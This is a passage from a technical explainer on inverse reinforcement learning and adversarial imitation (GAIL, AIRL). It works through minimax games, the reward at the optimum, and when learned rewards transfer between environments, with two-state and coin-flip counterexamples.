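Now suppose that the second feature in the worked example is harmful. The mixture has 0.473 of it, compared with the expert's 0.3, so the extra 0.173 is a loss rather than a gain. If the true reward is w₁ times the first feature minus w₂ times the second, the learner's return minus the expert's is 0.173 × (w₁ − w₂), and the learner does worse than the expert whenever w₂ is greater than w₁.

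If the designer had entered the second feature with a minus sign, the learner would have used policy A on every run, because A beats the expert by 0.4 on the first feature and has 0.1 less of the second, which is harmful. Only the designer's assumption differs between the two cases, so the improvement on the expert comes from the assumed signs, not from the demonstrations. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the same game, noting that a learner who outperforms a suboptimal expert is partly ignoring the expert and relying on prior knowledge of the reward.

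When a feature's sign is uncertain, Syed and Schapire recommend including both the feature and its negative, which reduces v* to zero. If every feature appears with both signs, the learner copies the expert, as in Abbeel and Ng's method.

### Inverse reinforcement learning as the same game

The critic does not have to use weighted sums of features. Let J_r(π) be the expected return of policy π under reward r, and let ψ(r) be a penalty that makes some rewards costly for the critic to use. The general game is

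min over π of max over r of [J_r(π_E) − J_r(π) − ψ(r)].

The payoff is now how much more reward the expert earns than the learner, and the learner tries to make this gap small. Without some penalty or limit, the critic could make any positive gap arbitrarily large by multiplying the reward by a large constant.

Ho and Ermon proved that this game, with an entropy bonus for the learner, gives the same policy as inferring a reward and then training on it. Write ρ_π(s,a) for the occupancy measure of π and ρ_E for the expert's. Expected return is then the sum of ρ_π(s,a) r(s,a) over all states and actions, and the payoff with the entropy bonus H(π) is

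L(π, r) = Σ (ρ_E(s,a) − ρ_π(s,a)) r(s,a) − ψ(r) − H(π).

Maximum causal entropy IRL looks for the reward under which the expert falls least short of the best policy, counting the penalty. In the game, this means that the critic moves first: IRL finds the r that maximises the minimum of L over policies. Call this reward r̃. Reinforcement learning then finds the policy that minimises L(π, r̃). Adversarial imitation reverses the order and looks for the policy that minimises the maximum of L over rewards. (Ho and Ermon write costs instead of rewards, which only flips signs.)

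The proof that both routes lead to the same policy has three steps.

1. Every occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy, π(a|s) = ρ(s,a)/Σρ(s,a′), and any average of occupancy measures is also an occupancy measure. The learner can therefore choose ρ from a convex set instead of choosing π.
2. As a function of ρ, L is strictly convex, like a bowl with a single lowest point, because of the entropy term. As a function of r, it is concave, provided that ψ is convex. The minimax theorem therefore applies, and r̃ and the imitation policy form a *saddle point*, where neither player gains by changing their choice alone.
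3. At a saddle point, the imitation policy minimises L(π, r̃). Reinforcement learning on r̃ minimises the same function, which has only one lowest point, so it finds the same policy.

For a fixed policy, the critic's best reply gives a payoff, apart from the entropy term, of

ψ*(ρ_E − ρ_π) = max over r of [Σ (ρ_E − ρ_π) r − ψ(r)],

where mathematicians call ψ* the *convex conjugate* of ψ. It measures the mismatch between the two occupancy measures. Inverse reinforcement learning followed by reinforcement learning therefore yields the policy that minimises ψ*(ρ_E − ρ_π) − H(π). This is the exact sense in which adversarial imitation is inverse reinforcement learning.

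The theorem establishes much less about the reward. Shaping leaves the expert's lead unchanged, so the critic's objective can favor the true reward over its shaped versions only if the penalty distinguishes between them.

The proof also assumes finitely many states and actions and unrestricted choices of policy and reward, but GAIL uses neural networks, often in continuous environments. Ho and Ermon left out the entropy bonus in eight of their nine test tasks. Without it, the function may have several lowest points, so the proof's last step is no longer valid.

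### How the penalty determines the method

Different penalties turn the general game into different methods. Leaving aside the entropy bonus, they compare as follows.

| Rewards open to the critic | What the learner minimises | Method |
|---|---|---|
| All, with no penalty | Infinite unless the occupancy measures match exactly | Exact matching |
| w·φ, with w of length at most 1 | Distance between μ(π) and μ_E | Abbeel and Ng |
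| w·φ, with non-negative w adding up to 1 | Largest shortfall on any one feature | Syed and Schapire |
| All positive rewards, with GAIL's penalty | How well a classifier can tell learner from expert | GAIL |

Exact matching is impractical because recordings cover only a tiny fraction of a large environment. The learner would have to avoid every state and action the expert happened not to visit. Weighted sums of features avoid this problem but can be too crude. On Ho and Ermon's simulated four-legged "ant", both feature-based methods did worse than choosing actions at random.

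GAIL's penalty allows any positive reward but charges the critic the average of r − log(1 − e^(−r)) over the expert's state-action pairs. To see where the classifier comes from, write the reward as r = −log(1 − D), with D between 0 and 1. The charge becomes −log(1 − D) − log D. Subtracting it from the reward leaves log D on the expert's pairs, while each of the learner's pairs contributes −r = log(1 − D). The critic therefore maximises

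E_expert[log D(s,a)] + E_learner[log(1 − D(s,a))],

which is the standard objective for training GAIL's discriminator. *Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2018) gives Ho and Ermon's result in this form.

Even behaviour cloning is a version of the game. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) showed that if the critic can only use rewards proportional to log p(a|s), where p is a candidate policy, then solving the entropy-regularised game is the same as fitting p to the expert's actions by maximum likelihood. Under such a reward, p is already the best policy, so the learner doesn't need to interact with the environment.

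### Compounding errors

The usual argument for the adversarial game over cloning is that its errors build up less over long tasks. *Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) made this precise for tasks of T steps. If the learner solves the game to within an average error of ε per step, its total return is at most 2εT below the expert's. The bound is 2εT² for methods, including cloning, that compare actions only in the expert's recorded states.

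Their cliff example shows why. One wrong action at the start, which the expert never takes, sends the learner over a cliff, where it loses a point on every remaining step. Suppose each run lasts T = 100 steps and the average error is ε = 0.001. A cloned policy can have this error and still fall in 10 per cent of runs, because it errs only at the first step of the expert's recordings (0.1/100 = 0.001). It loses about 0.1 × 100 = 10 points per run on average. In the adversarial game, the critic also evaluates the learner's own runs and can penalise every step at the bottom of the cliff. With the same average error, the learner can fall only about once in a thousand runs, so it loses about 0.1 points per run on average.

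This comparison favours the game somewhat, because the same ε is much harder to reach in the game. In the example, the learner has to be a hundred times less likely to make the fatal mistake. Swamy and colleagues proved that when mistakes are this hard to recover from, a fixed rate of wrong actions can lead to losses that grow with T² whatever the training method, and they concluded that matching rewards is no "silver bullet" in such tasks.

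The game can also be much harder to solve than behavioral cloning. In a tree where each of 4 actions leads to a different state, a learner matching rewards over 10 steps may have to search 4¹⁰, or about a million, action sequences, while cloning only requires 10 separate choices among 4 actions.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, then showed that cloning itself can avoid the quadratic shortfall in reward. They analysed cloning with the logarithmic loss, which is −log of the probability the policy gives to the expert's action. Suppose the expert is deterministic, the set of candidate policies Π contains the expert's, and the same policy applies at every step. With n demonstrations and rewards between 0 and 1, the shortfall is then at most of order T log|Π|/n, whereas the standard analysis gave T² log|Π|/n. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game,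 the shortfall as a fraction of the possible reward did not grow with the length of the task.

The two results are compatible. Swamy and colleagues hold the error per step fixed as tasks get longer, while Foster and colleagues hold the number of demonstrations fixed, and longer demonstrations can reduce the error per step. Foster and colleagues also found that quadratic growth is unavoidable in the worst case if the expert acts randomly. The case for adversarial imitation therefore depends on whether the expert's reward is easier to learn than the expert's policy, and not on the T² bound alone.

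### When the game needs fewer demonstrations

*Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Li, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) presents an algorithm called MB-AIL. It updates the reward to increase the expert's return relative to that of the learner's recent policies. It also keeps every model of the dynamics that fits the observed transitions nearly as well as the best one, and picks the policy and model with the highest predicted return. This encourages the learner to explore where the dynamics are still uncertain.

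To keep the loss to at most ε on a return scaled to lie between 0 and 1, MB-AIL needs on the order of σ² log|R|/ε² demonstrations. Here |R| is the effective number of candidate rewards, and σ² is the largest variance of the expert's return under any of them. Cloning a stochastic expert needs about σ² log|Π|/ε², where |Π| is the effective number of candidate policies. The adversarial method therefore needs fewer demonstrations when the designer can narrow down the reward more than the policy. With only one candidate reward, it becomes ordinary reinforcement learning and needs no demonstrations.

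Cloning needs fewer demonstrations when the expert is simple and deterministic and the environment is unpredictable. The number then grows only as 1/ε, because cloning just has to copy actions, while an adversarial learner also has to estimate how often the expert reaches each state. Li and colleagues also proved that when the expert's return varies, every imitation method needs at least on the order of σ²/ε² demonstrations in the worst case, however much it interacts with the environment. MB-AIL comes within a factor of log|R| of that limit.

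They tested a neural-network version with 64 demonstrations per task. On a simulated humanoid, it scored 5,816, close to the expert's 5,885, while GAIL scored 1,614 and behavioral cloning scored 343. The gains were small or absent on two easier tasks. GAIL had matched the expert in Ho and Ermon's humanoid experiments, so these comparisons probably depend a good deal on the setup.

A learner that knows the reward must still learn the dynamics. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) constructs two-step tasks in which the learner knows the true reward and can ask the expert what to do in any state it reaches. In the worst case, the learner still needs a number of rounds proportional to the number of states divided by ε, because the reward identifies the good states but not the actions that lead to them.

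Penalties can reduce the amount of data needed. In *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) penalise both large rewards and policies that stray from a reference policy. With both penalties fixed, the numbers of demonstrations and practice runs each need to grow only with 1/ε, even for an expert whose policy is stochastic. This does not contradict the lower bound of Li and colleagues, because ε measures the error in the penalised game, not the shortfall from the expert's true return.

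Another way to reduce interaction with the environment is to start from a cloned policy, as Ho and Ermon suggested. In later experiments, this helped little because the policy got worse early in adversarial training. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, traced the problem to the critic, which still starts with a random reward. Training on that reward undoes the benefit of cloning. They therefore start the critic from the cloned policy too, with the reward log π(a|s). Under the maximum causal entropy model, this approximates a shaped version of the expert's reward, which is enough for comparing the learner with the expert as long as the dynamics stay the same.

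## How adversarial inverse reinforcement learning extracts a reward

A discriminator's reward can train an imitator well but mislead a learner when the dynamics change. AIRL uses nearly the same training loop as GAIL, but its discriminator follows a formula with an explicit reward term, which the user can extract after training and use elsewhere. The formula came from work on a computational problem in maximum entropy IRL.

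### The sum over all trajectories

When the dynamics are deterministic, the maximum entropy model gives a trajectory τ the probability

p(τ) = exp(r(τ)) / Z.

Here r(τ) is the total reward along the trajectory, and Z is the sum of exp(r(τ)) over every trajectory the dynamics allow, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. To fit the reward by maximum likelihood, the algorithm looks for the r that makes the recorded trajectories as probable as possible. It maximises

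(average of r(τ) over the demonstrations) − log Z.

Raising the reward equally on every trajectory doesn't make the demonstrations more likely, because log Z rises by the same amount. The reward has to be higher on what the expert did than on the alternatives.

Z is hard to compute because it sums over every trajectory, and with two actions and 100 steps there can be 2¹⁰⁰ of them, or about 10³⁰. *Importance sampling* estimates the sum from a few samples. If a sampler draws each trajectory with probability q(τ), the average of exp(r(τ))/q(τ) over its draws estimates Z.

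The accuracy of the estimate depends on the sampler. Suppose there are 1,000 possible trajectories, and one has a reward of 10 while the rest have a reward of 0, so that Z is e¹⁰ + 999, or about 23,000. A sampler that draws 50 trajectories uniformly at random misses the good one 95 per cent of the time, which gives an estimate of 1,000. If it draws the good one once, the estimate is about 440,000. The ideal sampler draws trajectories in proportion to exp(r(τ)), because every ratio then equals Z. This sampler is also the policy that maximises reward plus entropy, so reinforcement learning can train it.

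Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, built an algorithm on this idea. It alternates between improving a policy on the current reward and using the policy's trajectories to re-estimate Z and correct the reward. The policy doesn't need to be optimal before each correction, which avoids the full round of reinforcement learning that Abbeel and Ng's method needs for every guess. (Finn, Levine and Abbeel write costs instead of rewards, which flips the signs.)

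They tested it on a real robot, using 25 to 30 demonstrations per task that people gave by guiding the robot's arm. The robot put a plate into the correct slot of a dish rack in every trial and poured almonds into a cup in 84.7 per cent of trials. An earlier method, whose sampler did not adapt, succeeded in 0 per cent of plate trials and 10 per cent of pouring trials. When they trained a new policy from scratch on the finished reward, success stayed at 100 per cent for the plate task but fell to 34 per cent for pouring. They concluded that for complex skills the learned rewards tend to explain the demonstrations only locally, and that a user could keep the policy and discard the reward.

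The formula for p(τ) also holds only for deterministic dynamics. Gleave and Toyer explain why multiplying it by the transition probabilities can give wrong predictions when the dynamics are stochastic. Suppose an expert can take either 4 points for certain or a gamble that gives 10 points with probability 0.01 and otherwise nothing. The certain option has weight e⁴ ≈ 55, winning the gamble has weight 0.01 × e¹⁰ ≈ 220, and losing it has weight 0.99. The model therefore predicts that the expert wins the gamble about 80 per cent of the time, although no policy can win it more than 1 per cent of the time.

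### Turning the sampler into a generator

Guided cost learning has a policy that produces trajectories and a reward that learns to rank the expert's above them. A *generative adversarial network* (GAN) has the same structure: a generator produces samples, such as images, and a discriminator learns to tell them from real data. If real data have distribution p and the generator's samples have distribution q, the best possible discriminator is

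D*(τ) = p(τ) / (p(τ) + q(τ)).

Most image generators cannot compute q, so the discriminator has to learn the whole ratio. A policy, however, gives the probability of each action it takes. Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, therefore put the known q into the discriminator and left it only the expert's distribution to learn, in the form that maximum entropy IRL assumes:

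D(τ) = (exp(r(τ))/Z) / (exp(r(τ))/Z + q(τ)).

If the environment has transition probabilities of its own, they appear in both distributions and cancel.

They then proved that training this GAN is the same as guided cost learning:

- The Z that minimises the discriminator's loss is the importance-sampling estimate of Z.
- With that Z, the gradient of the discriminator's loss with respect to the reward is the gradient of the maximum-likelihood objective.
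- The generator's objective, log D − log(1 − D), is the reward plus the policy's entropy, minus the constant log Z.

Training the classifier therefore fits a reward by maximum likelihood. The best reward does not depend on the current policy, since D is optimal when exp(r(τ))/Z equals the expert's distribution, whatever q is. GAIL does not use the policy's known probabilities, and its reward stays implicit in the discriminator, which users discard after training.

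Rawat and Rust relate adversarial training to an estimation method from economics, the *method of simulated moments*, which adjusts a model until its averages match those in the data. With enough data, using a logistic classifier to separate real from simulated behaviour is equivalent to this method with the best possible weighting of the averages. The discriminator learns which averages are informative, whereas Abbeel and Ng had to choose theirs by hand.

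### Why whole trajectories trained badly

Finn, Christiano and colleagues gave a proof but no experiments. Fu and colleagues implemented the method, which they call GAN-GCL, and gave it 50 expert demonstrations per task. It worked only on the simplest of the four tasks, balancing a pendulum. On a simulated swimmer it scored −10.6, compared with 141.1 for the expert and −11.5 for random actions.

Fu and colleagues blame high variance and overfitting. With 50 demonstrations, a discriminator that classifies whole trajectories gets only 50 examples of expert behaviour, which a neural network can easily memorise. If each demonstration lasted 1,000 steps, a discriminator that classified single steps would get 50,000 examples.

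Small differences also add up over a long trajectory. If the expert's actions look slightly more expert-like than the learner's, by 0.05 in log-odds per step, the difference over 200 steps is 10 and D is 0.99995, so the discriminator can learn little more from that trajectory. The policy also gets only one score for the whole trajectory, with little information about which actions raised or lowered it.

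### The single-step discriminator

The log-odds of a whole trajectory are a sum over its steps. If f(s,a) is the learned reward for one step, then

log D(τ) − log(1 − D(τ)) = Σ [f(s,a) − log π(a|s)] + constant.

Fu and colleagues took the contribution of a single step and built a discriminator from it:

D(s,a) = exp f(s,a) / (exp f(s,a) + π(a|s)).

The policy supplies π(a|s), and a neural network learns f. As in the trajectory version, the policy's reward is the log-odds, which simplify in three lines:

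1 − D(s,a) = π(a|s) / (exp f(s,a) + π(a|s))

D(s,a) / (1 − D(s,a)) = exp f(s,a) / π(a|s)

log D(s,a) − log(1 − D(s,a)) = f(s,a) − log π(a|s).

The average of −log π(a|s) over the policy's own actions is the policy's entropy. The learner therefore maximises the expected sum of f plus entropy, which is the objective of the maximum causal entropy model with f as the reward. Other formulas built from D don't lead to this objective. On the swimmer, the single-step method scored 139.1, almost as much as the expert.

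The discriminator maximises the same objective as GAIL's, E_expert[log D] + E_learner[log(1 − D)]. When f rises slightly, log D rises at rate 1 − D and log(1 − D) falls at rate D, so the gradient is

E_expert[(1 − D)∇f] − E_learner[D∇f].

Each update raises f on the expert's pairs and lowers it on the learner's, most strongly where the classifier is wrong. If D is 1/2 for every pair, the update's gradient is half of E_expert[∇f] − E_learner[∇f], which has the same form as the gradient of maximum-likelihood IRL.

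Gleave and Toyer prove that the two gradients match in an undiscounted, deterministic task if f is already the advantage function of some reward and the policy is optimal for that reward. But nothing ensures that f is an advantage function during training, and practitioners routinely use AIRL on discounted tasks. The theorem helps explain why AIRL often works, but it does not prove that AIRL converges. *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020) similarly shows that if the learner can match the demonstrations perfectly, the maximum-likelihood reward is a stationary point once training has converged. It does not show that training will reach that point.

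### What changes when the classifier sees one step

Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, points out that AIRL's single-step discriminator is not the trajectory classifier applied to a single step. A true single-step classifier would have to account for how often the expert and the learner reach each state, but AIRL's formula contains only the probability of the action.

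The consequence follows from the formula for the best discriminator. With ρ_E and ρ_π for the expert's and learner's occupancy measures, the best odds are ρ_E(s,a)/ρ_π(s,a). Each occupancy measure is the frequency of the state, ρ(s), times the probability of the action, so setting the odds equal to exp f(s,a)/π(a|s) gives

f(s,a) = log π_E(a|s) + log(ρ_E(s)/ρ_π(s)).

The last term depends on where the learner currently goes. If the learner visits a state half as often as the expert, f is higher there by log 2, or about 0.69. The term helps training by drawing the learner towards states it visits too rarely, but it is not part of the expert's reward. The term is zero everywhere only when the learner visits every state as often as the expert does. The single-step version therefore loses an advantage of the trajectory version, whose best reward is the same for every policy.

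*Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that if the discriminator is optimal at every stage, the learner minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its own occupancy measure and the expert's. This divergence is especially high when the learner often does things that the expert rarely does.

Fu and colleagues found that IRL methods often learn rewards that explain behaviour only near the current policy. The reward can lose the signal it gave to earlier policies, which is a problem for a new learner starting from scratch because it will at first behave much like those policies. To reduce the problem, they also trained the discriminator on the learner's trajectories from the previous 20 iterations.

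### The reward at the optimum

Suppose that training succeeds and the learner's policy equals the expert's, π_E. The best discriminator then outputs 1/2 for every pair, so exp f(s,a) must equal π_E(a|s). Taking logarithms and using the maximum causal entropy formula for the policy gives

f(s,a) = log π_E(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s) = A(s,a).

The learned f is the expert's advantage function.

At this point, the policy's training reward, f − log π, is zero for every pair, so it is as useless as GAIL's constant. Fu and colleagues argue that GAIL provides nothing else, because its unrestricted discriminator represents only the difference between the expert and the learner, and no difference remains. AIRL's discriminator represents this difference as f − log π, so the user can still extract f even though the two terms cancel.

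Behaviour cloning also yields log π_E(a|s), as does adding log π(a|s) to the log-odds of GAIL's final discriminator, so this gain is smaller than it may appear. Kang concludes that AIRL's discriminator at this point identifies only the expert's choice probabilities. Fu and colleagues call the advantage a heavily "entangled" reward, because its value for each action depends on what the optimal policy would do under the training dynamics.

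### Separating the reward from the shaping

Fu and colleagues therefore divided f into two learned functions:

f(s,a,s') = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s).

The function g is meant to be the reward, and γh(s') − h(s) is a shaping term with h as its potential. The division works because the advantage already has this form. If the true reward r(s) depends only on the state and the dynamics are deterministic, then Q(s,a) = r(s) + γV(s'), and

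A(s,a) = r(s) + γV(s') − V(s).

Setting g = r and h = V therefore gives the right f. To represent the advantage, f must depend on the action even when the reward does not. The term γh(s') provides this dependence because the action affects the next state.

Under conditions on the dynamics, every perfect solution has g(s) = r(s) + k₁ and h(s) = V(s) + k₂ for constants k₁ and k₂. The constants must cancel in f, so k₁ = (1 − γ)k₂. With γ = 0.9, adding 1 to the reward in every state means adding 10 to every value, since an extra point per step forever has a discounted total of 10. Adding a constant to the reward does not change the best policy if the task never ends.

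The full algorithm runs as follows.

1. Collect expert trajectories and initialise the policy π and the functions g and h.
2. Run π in the environment and record its transitions (s, a, s').
3. Train g and h by logistic regression, so that D = exp f/(exp f + π) separates the expert's transitions from the learner's.
4. Give each of the learner's transitions the reward log D − log(1 − D).
5. Improve π on these rewards with any reinforcement-learning method, and return to step 2.

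When training ends, the user keeps g as the learned reward and discards h. In their robot simulations, Fu and colleagues used a linear function for g and a small neural network for h. They updated the policy with the same method as GAIL, which limits the size of each update.

The algorithm separates reward from shaping only to the extent that it reaches the optimum. *Hybrid-AIRL* (2025) warns that adversarial training alone does not guarantee that f agrees with the true reward, and that a policy that does well under f may do poorly under the true reward. Its method adds a supervised loss to the discriminator's objective.

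### A world with two states

A world with two states is enough to show the whole calculation. The reward is 0 in state 1 and 1 in state 2. In each state the expert can "stay" or "move" to the other state. The discount factor is 0.9, and the entropy bonus has weight 1.

Both next states are available from either state, so the soft value is

V(s) = r(s) + log(exp(0.9V₁) + exp(0.9V₂)).

The logarithm is the same for both states, so V₂ = V₁ + 1. Substituting this into the equation for state 1 gives V₁ = 0.9V₁ + log(1 + e^0.9) = 0.9V₁ + 1.241, so V₁ = 12.41 and V₂ = 13.41. Both values are higher than 10, the most the reward alone could contribute, because they include the entropy bonus.

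Heading for state 2 has a Q that is higher by 0.9 × (13.41 − 12.41) = 0.9. The expert therefore does so with probability e^0.9/(1 + e^0.9) = 0.711, and heads for state 1 with probability 0.289. The logarithms of these probabilities are −0.341 and −1.241. The decomposition gives the same numbers:

| State and action | Next state | r(s) + γV(s') − V(s) | log π_E(a\|s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, stay | 1 | 0 + 0.9 × 12.41 − 12.41 = −1.241 | −1.241 |
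| 1, move | 2 | 0 + 0.9 × 13.41 − 12.41 = −0.341 | −0.341 |
| 2, stay | 2 | 1 + 0.9 × 13.41 − 13.41 = −0.341 | −0.341 |
| 2, move | 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 12.41 − 13.41 = −1.241 | −1.241 |

Suppose f already has these values and the learner still chooses each action half the time. Since log 0.5 = −0.693, the learner's reward is −0.341 + 0.693 = 0.352 for heading to state 2 and −1.241 + 0.693 = −0.548 for heading to state 1, so it shifts towards state 2. If it heads there 90 per cent of the time, the rewards become −0.236 for state 2 and about 1.06 for state 1, so it shifts back towards state 1. At 71.1 per cent, both rewards are zero and D is 1/2 everywhere.

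Suppose the two actions swap effects, so that "stay" takes the learner to the other state and "move" leaves it where it is. A learner that trains on log π_E(a|s), stored as a score for each state and action, still earns −0.341 for choosing "move" in state 1 or "stay" in state 2, but the first now keeps it in state 1 and the second takes it there. With the entropy bonus, the best policy for this reward is to choose each action as often as the expert did. The learner therefore heads for state 1 on 71.1 per cent of steps, and its average true reward falls from 0.711 per step to 0.289. Without the entropy bonus, it would go to state 1 and remain there.

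A learner trained on g, which is 0 in state 1 and 1 in state 2 up to a constant, does as well as before. Each state is still reachable from the other, so the values do not change. The learner uses the opposite actions to head for state 2 with probability 0.711, and its average reward is again 0.711.

As with the swapped controls in the lorry example, the stored reward for an action still includes the value of a state the action no longer leads to. This could also happen in AIRL if g could depend on the action. Choosing g(s,a) = log π_E(a|s) with h = 0 gives the same f as the true reward would on every transition in the original world, so training the discriminator would not favour the true reward. Restricting g to states rules out that solution, but it requires assuming that the expert's reward does not depend on actions.

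## When a reward learned in one environment is the true one

Fu and colleagues claimed that if the expert's true reward depends only on the state, then a state-only reward that explains the expert in one suitable environment gives the right behaviour in every other environment. The claim is correct for deterministic dynamics. The proof for random dynamics has a gap, and closing it requires a stronger condition on what the expert's actions can do.

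### Linked states

Two states are *linked* if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them. Dynamics are *decomposable* if every state is linked to every other. Fu and colleagues state in Theorem 5.1 that if a true reward r(s) and a learned reward r′(s) give the same optimal policy under decomposable dynamics, then r′ is disentangled with respect to all dynamics.

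The deterministic case has a short proof. Under the maximum causal entropy model, two rewards give the same policy only if their advantages are equal, so there is some function f with Q′(s,a) = Q(s,a) − f(s) and V′(s) = V(s) − f(s). Writing each Q as the reward plus the discounted value of the next state s′ gives

r′(s) + γ[V(s′) − f(s′)] = r(s) + γV(s′) − f(s),

which simplifies to

r′(s) − r(s) = γf(s′) − f(s).

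The left side does not depend on the action, so f(s′) must be the same for every state the expert could reach from s. Linked states therefore have equal f. If all states are linked, f is a constant c, and r′ is the true reward minus the harmless constant (1 − γ)c. The same argument proves the earlier result that AIRL's g and h are correct up to constants.

The road with the lorry meets the condition. A car behind the lorry can end up behind or beside it, and a car beside the lorry can end up beside it or clear, so all three states are linked. The condition fails for a robot that has to move to an adjacent square of a chequered floor at every step, because no square leads to both colours. With γ = 0.9, adding 9 to the reward on black squares and subtracting 10 on white ones has no effect on the robot's behaviour, because the −10 on the next white square is discounted to −9 and cancels the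 9. In a new environment where the robot can stand still, the altered reward would encourage it to wait on a black square. If the demonstrator could already stand still, the two colours would be linked and the problem would not arise.

### Actions that make no difference

Theorem 5.1 is false for random dynamics, as an example with two states shows. A coin flip chooses the next state whatever the expert does, so each state can lead to both and all states are linked. The reward depends only on the state, so the expert's actions affect neither the reward nor the next state, and the expert takes every action equally often. If the true reward is 0 in state 1 and 1 in state 2, the reverse would explain this behaviour just as well, as would any other state-only reward. An agent trained on the reverse reward would head for the wrong state as soon as its actions had an effect.

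The error is in one step of the proof. With random next states, the equation above becomes

r′(s) − r(s) = γE[f(s′) | s,a] − f(s).

This requires the *expected* value of f to be the same for every action, but Fu and colleagues conclude that f itself must be the same in every next state. In the coin-flip world, f can be −1 in state 1 and 1 in state 2. Its average is zero under every action, and it turns the rewards (0, 1) into (1, 0).

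Cao and colleagues also noticed that linked states are not enough to identify the true reward. Their counterexample is an environment with only one action, where every transition is possible but watching the expert reveals nothing about the reward.

Theorem 5.2 goes in the other direction. If the true reward is state-only, a learned reward that is disentangled for all dynamics must be state-only too. For rewards that score a state and an action, the coin-flip world gives a quick proof. The expert there takes all actions equally often, so a reward that favoured one of them would predict the wrong policy. But Fu and colleagues state the theorem for rewards that can also depend on the next state, and r(s) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) is then an exception. It is not state-only, yet it gives the right policy under all dynamics because the potentials cancel.

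### One free number per state

How much an expert's policy leaves open has an exact answer. Cao and colleagues proved that for any policy π that gives every action some probability, and any function v of the state, exactly one reward makes π optimal and has v as its value function:

r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s,a) v(s′), summing over next states s′.

Setting v to zero gives the cloned reward, log π(a|s), and every other choice of v fits the demonstrations just as well.

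With n states and k actions, a reward consists of nk numbers. The policy gives only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1, so n numbers in the reward remain free. On the road with the lorry, the reward has six numbers, and knowing the policy perfectly still leaves three of them free.

Assuming a state-only reward can remove this freedom. The formula must then give the same result for every action, so comparing each action a with a fixed action a₀ gives

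log π(a|s) − log π(a₀|s) = γ Σ [T(s′|s,a) − T(s′|s,a₀)] v(s′).

These are n(k − 1) equations in n unknowns, the values of v. For many policies no v solves them all, so no state-only reward explains the expert. When a solution exists, it determines the reward up to a constant, provided that constant functions are the only functions of the state whose expected next value is the same under every action. The proof of Theorem 5.1 needed the same property. In the coin-flip world every function has the same expected next value under every action, so the condition fails. In the earlier two-state world, where the expert chooses the next state, the equations give v(2) − v(1) = 1, which recovers the true reward up to a constant.

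Cao and colleagues also showed that linked states are enough if the dynamics are deterministic, or if each state has as many actions with linearly independent transition probabilities as it has possible next states. If transition probabilities are drawn independently at random for each action, just two actions are enough with probability 1.

### A defence based on rank

Several later studies found that AIRL's rewards transferred poorly, and some critics blamed the idealised conditions of its theory. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) defended the method by replacing decomposability with a condition from linear algebra. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and Zhou, 2024) then argued that large environments almost always satisfy this condition.

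Let P be the matrix of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state when the expert's policy picks the actions, and let I be the identity matrix. The condition is

rank(P − I) = |S| − 1,

where |S| is the number of states. Each row of P adds up to 1, so every constant f solves (P − I)f = 0, and the rank condition means that nothing else does. Zhang and colleagues present it as both necessary and sufficient for recovering the reward up to a constant when γ approaches 1.

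In their proof, they write the difference r′(s) − r(s) as b(s) and average its equation over the expert's actions to get (γP − I)f = b. They then set b = 0, find that f is constant, and conclude that b is constant too. But b is the unknown error in the reward, so setting it to zero assumes what they are trying to prove. For any γ below 1, γP − I is invertible, so every b has a matching f and the averaged equation does not restrict the error. The restriction comes from requiring the equation to hold for each action separately, and averaging removes that requirement.

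The coin-flip world passes the test even though its state-only reward is completely undetermined. Every entry of P is 1/2, so P − I has rows (−1/2, 1/2) and (1/2, −1/2), and its rank is 1, which equals |S| − 1.

The condition is not necessary either. In the earlier paper, Zhang and colleagues conclude that AIRL cannot recover the reward for a three-state matrix whose states are linked but which fails the rank test. The middle state leads to each of the three states with probability 1/3, and the other two lead only to themselves. But those probabilities could come from an expert who chooses equally often among three actions in the middle state, each leading to a different state for certain. The dynamics are then deterministic and all states are linked, so the short proof applies and the reward is determined up to a constant.

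The random-matrix argument has the same weakness. Zhang and colleagues treat P as unknown and give each row a flat Dirichlet distribution, so all possible sets of transition probabilities are equally likely. They prove that as the number of states grows, P − I has one singular value equal to zero and the rest close to 1, so the rank condition holds with high probability. Simulations with 900 and 2,500 states show the same pattern. But if we draw such a matrix and use it for every action, P has the same distribution and satisfies the rank condition just as often, yet we still can't learn anything about a state-only reward from the expert's behaviour.

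The argument needs Cao and colleagues' condition on how transitions *differ* between actions, which makes the rank condition unnecessary. The optimistic conclusion still holds for environments where each action has its own independently drawn transition matrix, but real environments are usually more structured. For example, a car can reach only nearby states in one step, and its driver cannot influence the weather.

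The defence also makes a practical claim, that poor transfer comes from the reinforcement-learning algorithm used inside AIRL. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) learns from fresh trajectories produced by the current policy, while soft actor-critic (SAC) reuses old trajectories and adds an entropy bonus. Zhang and colleagues first argued that SAC's entropy bonus leaves a term in the learned reward that depends on the source dynamics. Their derivation assumes an expert without this bonus, but AIRL models the expert as having one too, and the two terms cancel if their weights are equal. The later paper instead attributes poor transfer to noise, because correcting for the difference between old and current policies makes updates more variable. That analysis uses importance-sampling ratios, which are not part of standard SAC.

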